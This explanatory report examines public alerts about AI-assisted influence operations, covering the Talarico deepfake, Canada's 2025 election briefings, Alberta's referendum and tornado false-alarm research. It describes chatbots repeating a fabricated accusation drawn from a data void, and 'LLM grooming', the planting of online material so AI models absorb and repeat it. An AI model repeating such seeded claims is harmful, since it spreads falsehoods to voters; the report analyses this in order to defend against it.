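# Public early warning of AI-driven influence operations: lessons from hazard forecasting

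## What is an AI-driven influence operation, and what would a public warning about one look like?

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to shift opinion or behaviour while hiding who is behind it. It is AI-driven when the people running it use artificial intelligence to plan, write, fake, translate, target or spread their material. Governments, university labs, AI companies and private firms now detect some of these operations while they are still running. They must then decide whether to tell the public, and how often, as weather services do with storms. An alert is a public notice that a particular operation is under way, issued while people can still act on it. Routine alerts go out on a regular schedule or under a standing rule, not only in emergencies.

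### The Talarico video

A case from the 2026 US midterm elections shows roughly how little time there is for an alert. In October a fake video appeared in which a man posing as a former pupil of James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the US Senate in Texas, falsely accused Talarico of sexual assault. The post tied the lie to a true detail by naming the San Antonio middle school where Talarico taught from 2011 to 2013. Events ran as follows:

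- In September somebody opened the X account that would post the video. It had few followers and gave the United States as its location, though X flagged a possible proxy, according to NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026), the fullest account of the sequence.
- On Tuesday 20 October, the day after early voting opened in Texas, the account posted two versions. Fifteen accounts that Darren Linvill, a Clemson University professor who tracks foreign propaganda, flagged as bots shared the post immediately.
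- About 12 hours later three accounts with large followings shared one of the videos in new posts. Researchers had already seen these accounts push stories from Storm-1516, their name for a Russian operation that stages fake videos and launders the claims through influencers. Other accounts then pasted the posts into replies to politicians and journalists.
- On the morning of 21 October, almost 24 hours in, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation when asked about it. Jessica Brandt describes this in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, drawing on tests by NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods.
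- The same day the real former pupil said of the video "it's not me", in a phone interview for Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026). Graphika, a firm that tracks influence operations, attributed the videos to Storm-1516 with high confidence, according to YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026).
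- By late on 21 October X had suspended the original account and one of the large ones. The other two large accounts had taken down their posts.
- On 27 October, a week before election day, copies were still online, some with hundreds of shares, according to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), an Associated Press report.

Alethea, a threat intelligence company, counted roughly 857,000 views of one of the two videos in its first 24 hours. Some coverage wrongly reported this as the number of people who watched. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) gives a later figure of 1.3 million views for a single post. It also cites a Bloomberg finding that another Russian network, Matryoshka, inflates its view counts with fake engagement. Matryoshka's clips can reach 200,000 views in an hour and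 then abruptly stop gaining views. That finding concerns different videos, but it is a good reason to treat any view count as a rough guide to how many voters saw something.

An alert could possibly have gone out in the first half-day, when the post had reached few accounts other than bots. Linvill's attribution rests partly on the fact that accounts sharing the new material had shared Storm-1516's earlier material, and somebody watching those accounts could have noticed this early. But no reporter had yet reached the real former pupil, and the audience was so small that an alert might have introduced the accusation to more people than the video had. The point when the three large accounts picked up the video looks like a better moment, because the audience was about to grow and the accounts had a record. By the end of 21 October, an issuer would have had a denial, a forensic judgement and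 a high-confidence attribution, but the video's peak day had passed. An alert then would still have come before most of the two weeks of voting, while copies of the video were circulating.

An invented example, using only what was public on 21 October, might run:

> A network that researchers link to Russia with high confidence is spreading a video in which a man says James Talarico abused him when he was a pupil. The man whose likeness it uses says that he is not in the video and that Talarico never abused him. Some AI chatbots have repeated the claim. The next update will be at noon tomorrow.

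### What counts as an influence operation

The most important conditions in the definition are coordination and concealment. An operation doesn't have to spread falsehoods to qualify. Musulan, Xia and colleagues (2025) make the same point in their research review, *Online Influence Campaigns*, where they note that what they call inauthentic activity can consist of true facts arranged in a misleading way. The operator doesn't have to be a foreign state either. Among those who run such campaigns, they list political parties, companies working under contract, volunteers with a cause and people who simply want the advertising money.

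In the same Texas race, a conservative nonprofit released AI-generated attack ads against Talarico, which Tuquero (2026), in *How James Talarico’s opponents use AI to boost false claims*, describes as part of a changing scene in political advertising. Such ads may mislead, but they fall outside the definition because the sponsor puts its name to them. An analysis reported in IBTimes UK's *MAGA X Accounts Accused of 'Manufacturing' James Talarico's Hospital Scandal* (2026) found 605 copied or near-identical posts spreading a false rumour about Talarico and a hospital, but no independent proof that anybody had coordinated them. People may simply have copied posts they liked. An agency that had announced an influence operation based on those posts might well have been wrong, and might never have found out.

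### What AI adds, stage by stage

When planning a campaign, operators can already sort social media users by their behaviour, engagement and profiles to find the more susceptible ones, and Musulan and colleagues argue that generative AI is making this targeting more sophisticated. The evidence is more concrete for the next stage, creating personas. According to an OpenAI disclosure recounted by Ahmed (2026) in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write their copy. The operatives tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets, and legitimate outlets published some of them.

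The Talarico video can be compared directly with an earlier Storm-1516 fake, which made much the same accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, in 2024. *Politifact Rates Video Attacking Talarico as a Pedophile to be AI Fake* (Ravitch, 2026) reposts a PolitiFact fact-check in which Linvill says the group hired an actor from West Africa for the Walz fake. In 2026 it used AI to imitate a real man, though there may still have been an actor underneath, since Linvill says face-swapping is a hallmark of the group. Using a real man's identity gave the story a real name and a real connection to the school, which made it harder to dismiss at a glance. It also gave fact-checkers someone to call, which is how they disproved the story within a day or so. AI does not always add much. Hany Farid, a Dartmouth professor who studies deepfakes, called a similar video aimed at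 Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio, a "fairly low-tech fake".

AI mainly reduces the labor needed to translate content and produce it in volume. A language model lets a small team write passably for voters whose language nobody on the team speaks. This matters to groups that work across borders. The Russian operations active in the midterms, for example, had also targeted elections in France and Germany that year. In 2024 Poynter, the journalism institute, compared modern operations with one from 1983, when a newspaper in India that the KGB had created ran a fake letter tracing AIDS to a research facility in Maryland. Linvill estimated that the modern equivalent, with AI as one tool among several, could be done in "a couple of days by a handful of people".

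In the newest stage, chatbots spread the claims. When a claim is a few hours old, there may be no reliable page about it, which researchers call a data void. A chatbot that searches the web then finds only pages from the people making the claim. AI Overview even cited pages that did not mention the matter. Brandt thinks Storm-1516 may have benefited by accident, but others connected with the group have openly described influencing AI as a goal. John Mark Dougan, whom NewsGuard's *Russian Propaganda Campaign Targets France with AI-Fabricated Scandals* places within the Storm-1516 apparatus, told a Moscow roundtable in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

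*AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026), however, reports on a test that NPR and NewsGuard built from false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. The age of the claims probably explains much of the difference from the Talarico case. If so, an early alert can also help people who don't read it, because it gives chatbots and search engines an authoritative source to find.

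### How an alert differs from its neighbours

Several other kinds of message warn people about manipulation. They differ in subject and timing, but studies of one kind are often cited as evidence about another.

| Message | What it is about | When it comes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness campaign | Manipulation in general | Any time | A poster urging people to check sources before sharing |
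| Prebunk | A misleading claim or technique that people are likely to meet | Before they meet it | A September clip on how fake whistleblower videos work |
| Alert | One operation | While it is running | The invented notice about the Talarico video |
| Fact-check | Whether one claim is true | After the claim has begun to spread | Lead Stories on 21 October |
| Content label | One post, image or video | Wherever the item appears | An "AI-generated" tag on the video itself |
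| After-the-fact report | One operation, at length | Once somebody has stopped it or it has ended | OpenAI on the invented journalists |

Prebunking prepares people for misleading claims or techniques before they encounter them. Its best-known form, inoculation, adds a weakened example and a refutation. A prebunk in September could have used the Walz video as its example without anyone needing to know that Talarico would be next, but people could not have learned from it that an operation was under way.

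Public warnings are harder to distinguish from fact-checks. Lead Stories checked whether the video was real by interviewing the man, running the clips through a detection tool (which scored them 99.1% and 99.8% likely to be AI-generated) and examining the lips and blinking. Its article did not attribute the video to any operation. Graphika's assessment did so the same day, and was the closest thing to an alert in this case. But voters will see a post on a firm's own website only if they look for it or a journalist passes it on. A public alert needs a channel that people already know, such as the weekly briefings Canada gave during its 2025 election.

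### The four parts of a warning system

UN bodies, chiefly the Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the World Meteorological Organization, treat a hazard warning as the visible part of a larger system with four components: knowledge of the risk, detection and forecasting, communication, and the ability to respond. A failure in any one of them can make the whole system fail, since even a perfect forecast is useless to a town with no sirens. The same framework applies to influence operations, though imperfectly.

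Knowledge of the risk means knowing who is exposed, to what, and when. For floods this is a map, while for elections it would be a calendar of sensitive dates, a list of likely targets and a file on each known operator's habits. Much of that existed before 20 October. Storm-1516 had a record of using fake accusers, and the start date for early voting in Texas was public.

Detection and forecasting is the part that has advanced furthest, and private companies and academics do most of it. Clemson, Graphika and Alethea all spotted or measured the Talarico videos within about a day. Forecasts are vaguer, closer to a seasonal outlook than to a storm track. Researchers said they expected more fakes, shifting towards voting and ballot counting around election day. Unlike storms, operators also study how others catch them and adapt.

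The communication part of the UN definition requires an official source and a timely, accurate message that people can act on. Texas voters got their warning from journalists, fact-checkers and a professor. The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which had publicly identified Russian fakes in earlier election cycles, did not respond to the Associated Press.

The comparison with hazard warnings is weakest when it comes to people's ability to respond. A family that hears a tornado warning can go to the basement, which protects them whether or not they trust the forecaster. Someone who reads an alert about a video can decline to share it, look for a second source, or discount its claim, but they will discount the claim only if they believe the alert. Institutions have stronger options. A platform can suspend accounts, a newsroom can hold a story, and an AI company can stop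 its chatbot from repeating an unsupported claim.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Forecasters score warnings with a simple table that sets what they announced against what happened.

| | Event happened | No event |
|---|---|---|
| Warning issued | Hit | False alarm |
| No warning | Miss | Correct silence |

A false alarm is a warning after which the announced event does not happen or turns out not to be what the issuer announced. The second case matters a great deal for influence operations. For example, an alert that correctly identifies a fake but blames Russia when a teenager in Ohio made it is a false alarm.

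Suppose an agency looks at 220 suspicious clusters of posts in a year, of which 20 really are influence operations and 200 are not. It issues 25 alerts. Fifteen concern real operations (hits) and ten do not (false alarms), which leaves five misses and 190 correct silences. Two ratios follow:

- The detection rate is the share of real events that the agency warned of: hits ÷ (hits + misses) = 15 ÷ 20, or 75%.
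- The false alarm ratio is the share of issued warnings that were false alarms: false alarms ÷ (hits + false alarms) = 10 ÷ 25, or 40%.

The false alarm ratio is easy to confuse with the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases that set off a warning. Here the false-positive rate is false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct silences) = 10 ÷ 200, or 5%. An engineer selling a detector will tend to quote that figure, but the public sees only the warnings, and 40% of those are false. The false alarm ratio rises when there is more harmless material. With 2,000 harmless clusters instead of 200 and the same detector accuracy, the agency would issue 100 false alarms and 15 hits, raising the ratio to 87%.

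Filling in the table is harder for influence operations than for tornadoes, which usually leave damage that a survey team can inspect. The 605 posts about Talarico and the hospital could belong in either column. Operations that nobody discovers also don't get counted as misses, so any published detection rate will probably be too high.

### Two expectations

One view is that routine alerts build resilience. People who have read about a video of a fake accuser would recognise it when it reaches them, and after several such alerts they may recognise the next fake without help. They would also already know the issuer, rather than first hearing from it in the last week of a campaign. Alerts would therefore improve discernment, the ability to tell true from false content. Belief in the fakes would fall, while belief in honest reporting would hold steady or rise.

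The rival expectation is that routine alerts make people cynical. People who hear about another convincing fake every week may conclude that anything could be fake, and so believe both true and false content less (general suspicion). They would then dismiss a real accusation from a real former pupil as readily as the fake one. False alarms could make people respond less to later warnings (the cry-wolf effect), and so could the number of warnings, even if every one were right (warning fatigue). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, said the Russians were trying "to generate a sense of chaos and anarchy", and on this view a weekly bulletin about their efforts would help them do it.

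## Who already warns the public, and what happened when Canada did it every week?

Canada has come closer than most countries to issuing routine alerts. Every Monday during the spring 2025 general election campaign, officials told journalists what they had seen foreign states doing online and how voters could protect themselves. Nobody designed the five briefings as an experiment, and the officials saw no significant use of generative AI by hostile states against the election. But they faced the same choices as anyone issuing alerts about AI-driven operations, and they later published the reasons for their decisions.

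### The panel and its threshold

The briefings grew out of the Critical Election Incident Public Protocol, which the Canadian government created in 2019 to settle who tells voters about interference during a campaign. Ministers are usually candidates themselves and could gain from announcing that a foreign state was helping a rival, so the protocol gives the decision to five senior civil servants. According to the Government of Canada's *Retrospective Report on the 45th General Election*, they are the Clerk of the Privy Council (the head of the civil service), the prime minister's national security and intelligence adviser, and the deputy ministers (the top civil servants in their departments) of foreign affairs, public safety and justice.

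The panel can make a formal announcement if all five members agree that an incident, or several incidents together, threatens the country's ability to have a free and fair election. At a 2026 hearing, transcribed in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #19 for Procedure and House Affairs*, the Bloc Québécois MP Christine Normandin asked whether the need for unanimity gives each member a sort of veto. Nathalie Drouin, who sat on the panel as national security adviser, replied that the members had never totally disagreed, and that practising on very difficult scenarios beforehand had helped. No panel has made a formal announcement in any of the three general elections since 2019.

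That is not very surprising, since an announcement would amount to telling voters that the election itself was in danger. But the high threshold meant officials could say little about smaller operations. Independent reviewers recommended better communication after the 2019 and 2021 elections. In January 2025 Marie-Josée Hogue, the judge who led a public inquiry into foreign interference, also urged the government to tell the public more. The Clerk then issued guidance that encouraged the panel to use milder measures, and the weekly briefings were the most visible of these. Drouin said the benefit was being able to communicate "even in situations that fell below the desired threshold".

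The panel's information came mainly from the Security and Intelligence Threats to Elections Task Force. This brings together the intelligence service, the signals intelligence agency, the federal police and a foreign ministry unit that monitors information manipulation. It produced 31 situation reports in about six weeks. A committee of senior officials went through them daily and made recommendations, and the panel met eight times. The Government of Canada's *Key Considerations for Panel Decisions* gives three criteria for assessing a threat:

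- how far the incident undermines Canadians' ability to have a free and fair election
- whether it could undermine the credibility of the election
- how confident officials are in the intelligence.

In choosing a response, the panel also considers the context, including the incident's reach, scale, source and lifespan, whether the information is new and credible, whether somebody has already debunked it, whether officials can attribute it, and how close election day is. It also considers whether disclosure might harm allies, national security or a police investigation. The document gives no numbers or weights for these factors, such as how many views make a wide reach, so the panel's decisions are a better guide to what it cared about.

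### Three operations, three decisions

The most detailed alert concerned Mark Carney, the prime minister and Liberal leader. On 7 April 2025, officials announced that Youli-Youmian, an anonymous blog and the most popular news account on the Chinese app WeChat, was running an information operation about him. The Government of Canada's notice that day, *Information operation on WeChat targeting the 45th General Election*, cites intelligence linking the account to a commission of the Chinese Communist Party. It describes two spikes of apparently coordinated activity, on 10 and 25 March. After the second, 30 smaller accounts kept reposting the articles about Carney for four days. The government published the notice in English, French, and both Traditional and Simplified Chinese to reach the people most likely to have seen the articles.

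The panel said it went public because of the operation's scale and scope. The boosted articles each drew between 85,000 and 130,000 interactions, compared with an average of about 30,000 for posts by the *People's Daily*, and the task force estimated one to three million views. But these figures cover all of WeChat, and the task force couldn't confirm how many of the views came from Canada. According to the notice, WeChat has over 1.3 billion users worldwide and over 1 million in Canada. If users in Canada were as likely as other users to open the articles, they accounted for about 800 to 2,300 of the views. The real number is probably much higher, because Canadians care more about Canadian politics, but even ten times as many would be a small audience in a national election.

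Officials handled a second operation much more cautiously at the same briefing. A network of websites was recycling election items, mostly about Carney, from Russian state-controlled media. Its posts got very few views and little engagement. The panel told officials to describe the tactics and the actors usually behind them without attributing this particular network, because naming it might have brought it more readers than it had found by itself. The Government of Canada (2025) gave a public account of the network in October 2025, when it released the task force's after-action report.

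Low engagement is a reasonable argument for silence if the operators want human readers. But officials at that briefing also talked about "large language model grooming", which means planting material online so that AI models absorb and repeat it. In a data void, a page that hardly anyone visits can still reach voters through a chatbot. The panel's criteria mention reach, but engagement figures don't measure reach through chatbots.

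The most difficult case involved Joe Tay, a Conservative candidate in the Toronto district of Don Valley North and a supporter of democracy in Hong Kong. In December 2024, the Hong Kong police had issued a warrant for his arrest and offered a bounty of HK$1 million (about C$185,000). During the campaign, coordinated accounts spread the warrant and claimed he was not competent to hold office. On some Chinese platforms that Canadians use, a search for his name returned only information about the bounty and warrant. The Canadian government calls this digital transnational repression, meaning a state's use of online tools to intimidate or silence its critics abroad.

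The panel dealt with it in stages:

- On 31 March officials gave a briefing about transnational repression in general. They left Tay out to protect his privacy and to avoid amplifying the campaign, which was getting little engagement.
- On 16 April the panel received new information about Tay and asked for more, including on possible barriers to his candidacy.
- On 17 April it decided that the election was still free and fair, including in Don Valley North, and that no formal announcement was necessary. But it thought the accumulation of incidents justified telling the public at the next briefing.
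- On 21 April, a week before election day, officials named Tay as the target and China as the source.

The last gap, of four days, matters because it overlapped with advance voting, which ran from 18 to 21 April. The panel reached its decision the day before advance voting began, and the public heard about it on the last day. Drouin told MPs that in an urgent case information could reach the right people within hours. Preparing the notice in four versions may have taken some of the time, but officials were also waiting for their regular Monday slot. A fixed schedule can delay urgent news, even though it makes weekly updates easier.

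| | Articles about Carney | Russian-linked websites | Campaign against Tay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | High, but Canadian share unknown | Low | High in December, low during the campaign |
| First public mention | 7 April, by name | 7 April, in general terms | 31 March in general terms, 21 April by name |
| Public attribution during the campaign | China | None | China |
| Main reason given | Scale and scope | Risk of amplification | Privacy and amplification in March, accumulation in April |

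Engagement explains the first two decisions fairly well, but it doesn't explain why officials disclosed the campaign against Tay, which had low engagement throughout. Engagement was also a poor measure of harm in his case, because when a platform filters a candidate out of its search results, the voters who fail to find him produce no engagement to count. The panel seems to have accepted in the end that a small operation could still be serious for the person it targeted, although its published criteria don't quite reflect this.

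### How people received the briefings

Some newspapers read the Carney notice as evidence that China wanted him to win. At the 2026 hearing, Conservative MP Michael Cooper quoted a *Toronto Sun* headline, "China actively promoting Carney Liberal campaign", and said the *National Post* had also found the material generally positive. According to openparliament.ca's transcript, Cooper had reviewed a translation of one of the main articles and cited descriptions of Carney as a tough guy and a saviour. He complained that the notice hid this positive portrayal by presenting Carney only as a target.

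Drouin called the material a "mixed bag" and said officials report facts without judging whether the content is positive. David Morrison, the deputy minister of foreign affairs, said his department had found just two articles. One was more or less favourable and the other much more negative, and officials had disclosed them because of the link to a foreign state.

Cooper had a point, though the headline went too far. The notice does mention "contrasting narratives", which first amplified Carney's stance towards the United States and then attacked his experience. But it never says plainly that the first article flattered him. Readers would have had to infer that from the article's title, "The US encounters a 'tough guy' Prime Minister", which appears in an endnote. Officials presumably left the praise out of the text to look neutral. This let newspapers present it as a discovery, which would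 have been much harder if the notice had said that one article praised Carney and the other attacked him.

The officials who wrote the notice worked for the man it described as the target. Before the campaign, the panel had tried to add an eminent outsider, but not all of the parties and Senate leaders agreed.

Researchers didn't adopt the government's description either. The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *The Canadian Information Ecosystem during the 2025 Federal Election* (2025), a report from a research centre at McGill University and the University of Toronto, lists the case as "Alleged Chinese pro-Liberal influence on WeChat". The next entry covers alleged Chinese influence favouring the Conservatives on RedNote, another Chinese app. The report classes both as minor.

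Others thought the government had warned too little. In openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #21 for Procedure and House Affairs*, Cooper pressed Vanessa Lloyd, the intelligence official who chaired the task force, on why no activity had met the threshold for a formal announcement. He argued that the threshold was very high because an operation would have to compromise the election across the whole country. Lloyd wouldn't say whether she agreed. The panel's account doesn't really support Cooper's reading, since the panel considered Don Valley North separately. Still, a party whose candidate had a bounty on his head understandably wanted something stronger than a press briefing.

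Cooper also asked several times how many other districts foreign states had targeted. Lloyd said she couldn't give the number of reports the task force had received, and she didn't answer the question about districts. Outsiders therefore can't work out the Canadian system's detection rate, because they don't know how many operations officials saw but didn't disclose.

### What the claim of success rests on

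The government presents the briefings as a success. Its report describes the media's reception as largely positive and says the public found the new approach generally effective. Drouin told MPs that "people really appreciated the weekly televised briefings". Tricia Geddes, the deputy minister of public safety, said the feedback was that communities had found the information extremely beneficial. The panel wants future panels to consider extending the briefings to more platforms and languages.

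These are the impressions of the people who ran the system. The panel's report cites no survey showing how many Canadians heard about the briefings, whether those people came to trust the election more or less, or whether they got better at recognising manipulation.

The other half of the claim is that no incident damaged Canada's ability to have a free and fair election. The briefings might have contributed to that, as might the private warnings to parties, the talks with platforms or the reminders to foreign diplomats. But Drouin also said that officials had seen no spike in interference during the election, and the task force described what it did see as small in scale, so the election provides little evidence about whether the briefings work.

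The Media Ecosystem Observatory did its own monitoring and also found no evidence of material covert foreign interference. This supports the official account of the threat, though the government paid for part of the Observatory's project too. The Observatory did find widespread AI-generated fake news, deepfakes and bots. Much of its apparent disagreement with the task force about AI comes from what each group counted. The task force was looking for hostile states, while the Observatory included scams that imitated Canadian news outlets to sell cryptocurrency.

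The Observatory's findings on public opinion are more relevant to the question of cynicism. Foreign interference was a central public concern even though the attempts appeared minor. The weekly warnings may have exaggerated the danger in people's minds, but the long public inquiry before the campaign and Donald Trump's repeated talk of annexing Canada during it could also explain the concern. Overall trust in the electoral process stayed relatively strong, but the partisan divide over it was widening, and claims of systematic fraud gained ground on X and YouTube late in the campaign. Without a comparable group of voters who heard no briefings, nobody can say what part the briefings played in any of this. The evidence supports little more than the conclusion that five weeks of briefings did not visibly destroy trust.

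The protocol requires an independent review after each general election, and the government has promised to publish the review of the 2025 election. Earlier reviews led to changes, including the briefings themselves, so a reviewer who asked for survey evidence might well get it next time.

### Alberta's referendum, without the briefings

On 19 October 2026, Albertans voted on ten questions, the last on independence. The federal panel had no role because it covers only federal elections. Alberta had no independent, non-partisan task force that could tell voters about interference as it happened, according to Unpublished's *Can Alberta Keep Foreign Meddling Out of Its Secession Vote?* (2026), a reposted magazine article. The Western Standard reported that Naheed Nenshi, leader of the province's opposition New Democrats, asked the federal intelligence service for public updates before the vote.

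One federal response was a short statement on 22 September from the new Foreign Influence Transparency Commissioner. The Office of the Foreign Influence Commissioner of Canada's *Statement from Commissioner Boegman regarding influence activities in the Alberta referendum* (2026) acknowledges concerns about foreign influence and reminds people working for foreign principals to register. It names no operation and doesn't tell voters what to look out for, so it can't replace an alert, though it fits the office's job of running a registry.

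Researchers and journalists gave most of the specific warnings, which reached different conclusions. The first was the most useful example of an alert about an AI-driven operation. In April, *Slopaganda* (Ross, Steel and colleagues, 2026) described 20 inauthentic YouTube channels that promoted Alberta's secession and its annexation by the United States and had nearly 40 million views in total. The researchers started with one channel that others had already exposed, searched YouTube using its video titles, and found more than 1,000 channels. Of these, 35 used almost identical phrasing in their video titles. The researchers checked those 35 by hand and removed any that were plausibly authentic or not focused on Alberta, which left 20. These used AI-generated voices and avatars, along with paid American actors who posed as locals but often mispronounced words in their scripts.

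The researchers called this a potential covert influence operation and said they couldn't establish who was behind it or why. If they had waited for attribution, they would have had nothing to publish. Because they didn't wait, Albertans could learn six months before the vote that these "local" channels showed no sign of being local, which is probably what most viewers needed to know.

In May another group of researchers warned that American and Russian actors were meddling in the debate and threatening Canada's "democratic integrity", Global News reported. In September *Alberta’s Referendum, Online* (Ross, Steel and colleagues, 2026) found no evidence of a covert, coordinated or disproportionate campaign by either country, although open American involvement had risen sharply in late August. Two days before the vote, Lett (2026) wrote in *The threat from outside Canada* that the intelligence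 service and academics had documented Russian-linked content farms posting thousands of misleading articles. He called Carney "alarmingly unconcerned" for saying little more than that Ottawa was monitoring the situation.

A patient reader can reconcile most of this, since the YouTube channels might belong to anyone, the Americans were mostly acting in the open, and a content farm can publish thousands of articles without much effect on the debate. But Albertans had to work this out themselves. In 2025, someone had at least briefed the public every Monday and could have said which earlier warnings still stood.

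Nearly 76% voted to stay in Canada, according to YAC News' *Canada Holds* (2026). Polls had already put support for staying at about two-thirds, so the warnings shouldn't be credited with the result. One warning was well timed, though. A few days before the vote, Global News' *As Alberta referendum nears, seeds to dispute results planted online* (2026) covered the Observatory's monitoring of the online debate. On 21 October, Barile (2026), in *Claims about fraudulent results in Alberta referendum false, expert says*, reported posts on X falsely claiming that somebody had dumped hundreds of thousands of mail-in ballots. The earlier warning was a forecast about a type of claim, so it didn't depend on knowing who would make the claim or on there being an operation.

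### How other issuers do it

Ross and his colleagues published their YouTube findings through the Canadian Digital Media Research Network, a group of research labs that the Observatory coordinates and the foreign ministry funds. The network's *Information Incident Response Protocol* (2024) has an unusually explicit rule for going public. An "incident commander" assesses each case on seven criteria, including how fast it is spreading, how much engagement it gets and who is affected. If the case is significant, the network typically notifies journalists, email subscribers and social media followers within two or three business days. The notice sets out what has happened and which questions the researchers will try to answer. The network publishes its findings over the next one to four weeks and marks any corrections.

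The protocol also requires a written record of every case the commander decides is not significant, for an annual report on "close-call incidents". A record like this would supply a count of the cases the issuer reviewed but did not warn about, which is part of what Cooper couldn't get from Lloyd.

A case from August 2024 shows why it can be wise to announce an investigation before reaching a conclusion. More than 100 suspicious accounts on X posted similar praise for a rally that the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre had held in Kirkland Lake, Ontario. Many of the accounts were outside Canada, which could easily have raised suspicion of a foreign government or the party itself. Investigators concluded that the source was probably one amateur using low-quality AI-generated text, according to the Media Ecosystem Observatory's web page *Canadian Digital Media Research Network*. A notice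 blaming a state would have been a false alarm. The method is slow for a viral fake, though. The Talarico video was posted on a Tuesday, and on the usual timetable a notice would have appeared on Thursday or Friday, after the video's peak.

France has had a dedicated state service, VIGINUM, since 2021. It sits under the prime minister's defence and security secretariat and studies publicly accessible online material. To count as foreign digital interference, an operation must involve a foreign actor, contain false or misleading content, use artificial or massive distribution, and threaten the nation's fundamental interests. VIGINUM reports to the government and publishes some of its findings as technical reports, often covering many months of activity. Its May 2025 report on Storm-1516, the group behind the Talarico video, analysed 77 operations. The report came too late to warn anyone about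 those operations, but it helps journalists and researchers recognise later ones by the group's methods.

Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency opened in January 2022 and within weeks was publicly countering a campaign that falsely accused Swedish social services of kidnapping Muslim children. The agency deals only with foreign influence aimed at Sweden. Much of its work is training and advising public bodies, so it often warns officials who will have to answer the public's questions.

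The FIMI-ISAC is a network of civil society groups that track foreign information manipulation. It is modelled on the information sharing and analysis centres that companies set up to warn one another about cybersecurity threats. ISD's *Assessment of Foreign Manipulation and Interference in the 2025 Polish Presidential Election* (2025) draws on 20 incident alerts and the work of 28 organisations and 90 practitioners. The public report came out on 13 August, ten weeks after the run-off. Such alerts can help platforms and newsrooms even if voters don't read them.

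AI companies see things that none of these groups can, because operators type their plans into the companies' products. OpenAI investigates accounts that break its usage policies, bans them, and describes some of the cases in public threat reports. It decides what to publish and when. Its October 2026 disclosure about the seven journalists invented by Iranian operatives followed this pattern, and by then real outlets had already published some of the journalists' stories. Banning an account quickly helps, but it doesn't remove articles already in circulation, and their readers would have benefited from an earlier warning.

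Only the Canadian government's briefings kept to a fixed weekly schedule, and five weeks is too short to learn much about warning fatigue.

| Issuer | Who is told | How fast | What triggers a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian government, 2025 | Journalists and the public, with separate briefings for parties | At a weekly briefing, 13 days after the second spike in the Carney case | Case-by-case decision by the panel |
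| Canadian research network | Journalists, subscribers, social media followers | Usually 2–3 business days | Significance on seven criteria |
| VIGINUM | The government, then the public through selected reports | Often months for public reports | Four conditions for foreign digital interference |
| Swedish agency | Public bodies, and sometimes the general public | Varies by case | Foreign influence aimed at Sweden |
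| FIMI-ISAC in Poland | Practitioners, then the public | Public report ten weeks after the run-off | An incident that members flag |
| OpenAI | Anyone who reads its reports or the coverage | After it bans the accounts | Breach of its usage policies, then its own choice to publish |

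## Do false alarms stop people from acting on hazard warnings?

American tornado forecasters have decades of experience with false alarms. About 74% of the tornado warnings the US National Weather Service issued over five years were false alarms, according to *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015). The service still tells people to take shelter as soon as they get a warning, and many do.

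Taking shelter makes sense even when three in four tornado warnings are false, because half an hour in the basement is a minor inconvenience and a tornado can kill. But even more people might take shelter if fewer warnings were false, so there could still be a cry-wolf effect. Researchers have looked for it in casualty records, surveys, hurricane evacuations and laboratory games, and they disagree about whether it exists.

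### Casualties and evacuations

Simmons and Sutter (2009) reported the most worrying result in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*. Using data on US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, they compared areas with different local false alarm ratios, holding other factors constant. Where the ratio was one standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries were 14% to 32% higher. The effect appeared whichever areas and periods they used to calculate the ratio. The national ratio fell during those years, and they estimated that this reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

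This study did not observe whether people took shelter. False alarms may well have kept some people from sheltering, but areas with high false-alarm ratios could also be more dangerous for other reasons, and a statistical model can adjust only for differences that have been measured. The Southeast, for instance, has many mobile homes and also gets many brief, weak tornadoes, which are probably harder to forecast.

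Two tornadoes killed 16 people in southern Georgia on 22 January 2017, 11 of them in two manufactured-home parks without storm shelters. The local forecast office issued more than 25 tornado warnings that day. Demuth, Vickery and colleagues (2022) interviewed 23 survivors for *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk* and found that they had followed the threat closely and responded as it changed. Many had nowhere safe to go. Someone looking only at the casualty figures could wrongly conclude that people had stopped listening to warnings. However, the people who died may have behaved differently from the survivors interviewed.

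Research on hurricanes has found less reason to worry about false alarms. In *Crying Wolf*, Dow and Cutter (1998) studied coastal residents of the Carolinas after hurricanes Bertha and Fran, which both threatened the two states in 1996 and came ashore in North Carolina. South Carolinians who had left home in July for Bertha, which missed them, had to decide in September whether to leave again for Fran. Dow and Cutter found no clear sign that the earlier false alarm kept people at home. But people have days to watch a hurricane's forecasts and make up their own minds. With a tornado they may have 15 minutes or less, so they have to rely much more on the warning itself.

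### What people say they did

Trainor and colleagues measured something closer to actual behaviour. After 17 severe weather events between 2008 and 2010, they telephoned households in the affected counties within about a month and asked 804 people what they had done. They then compared the answers with each county's false alarm ratio over three years.

People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken any protective action. The published coefficients imply that a rise of ten percentage points in the ratio reduced the odds of taking some protective action by about 18%, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing by about 39%. In a group split evenly between sheltering and doing nothing, such a rise would reduce the share sheltering to about 38%.

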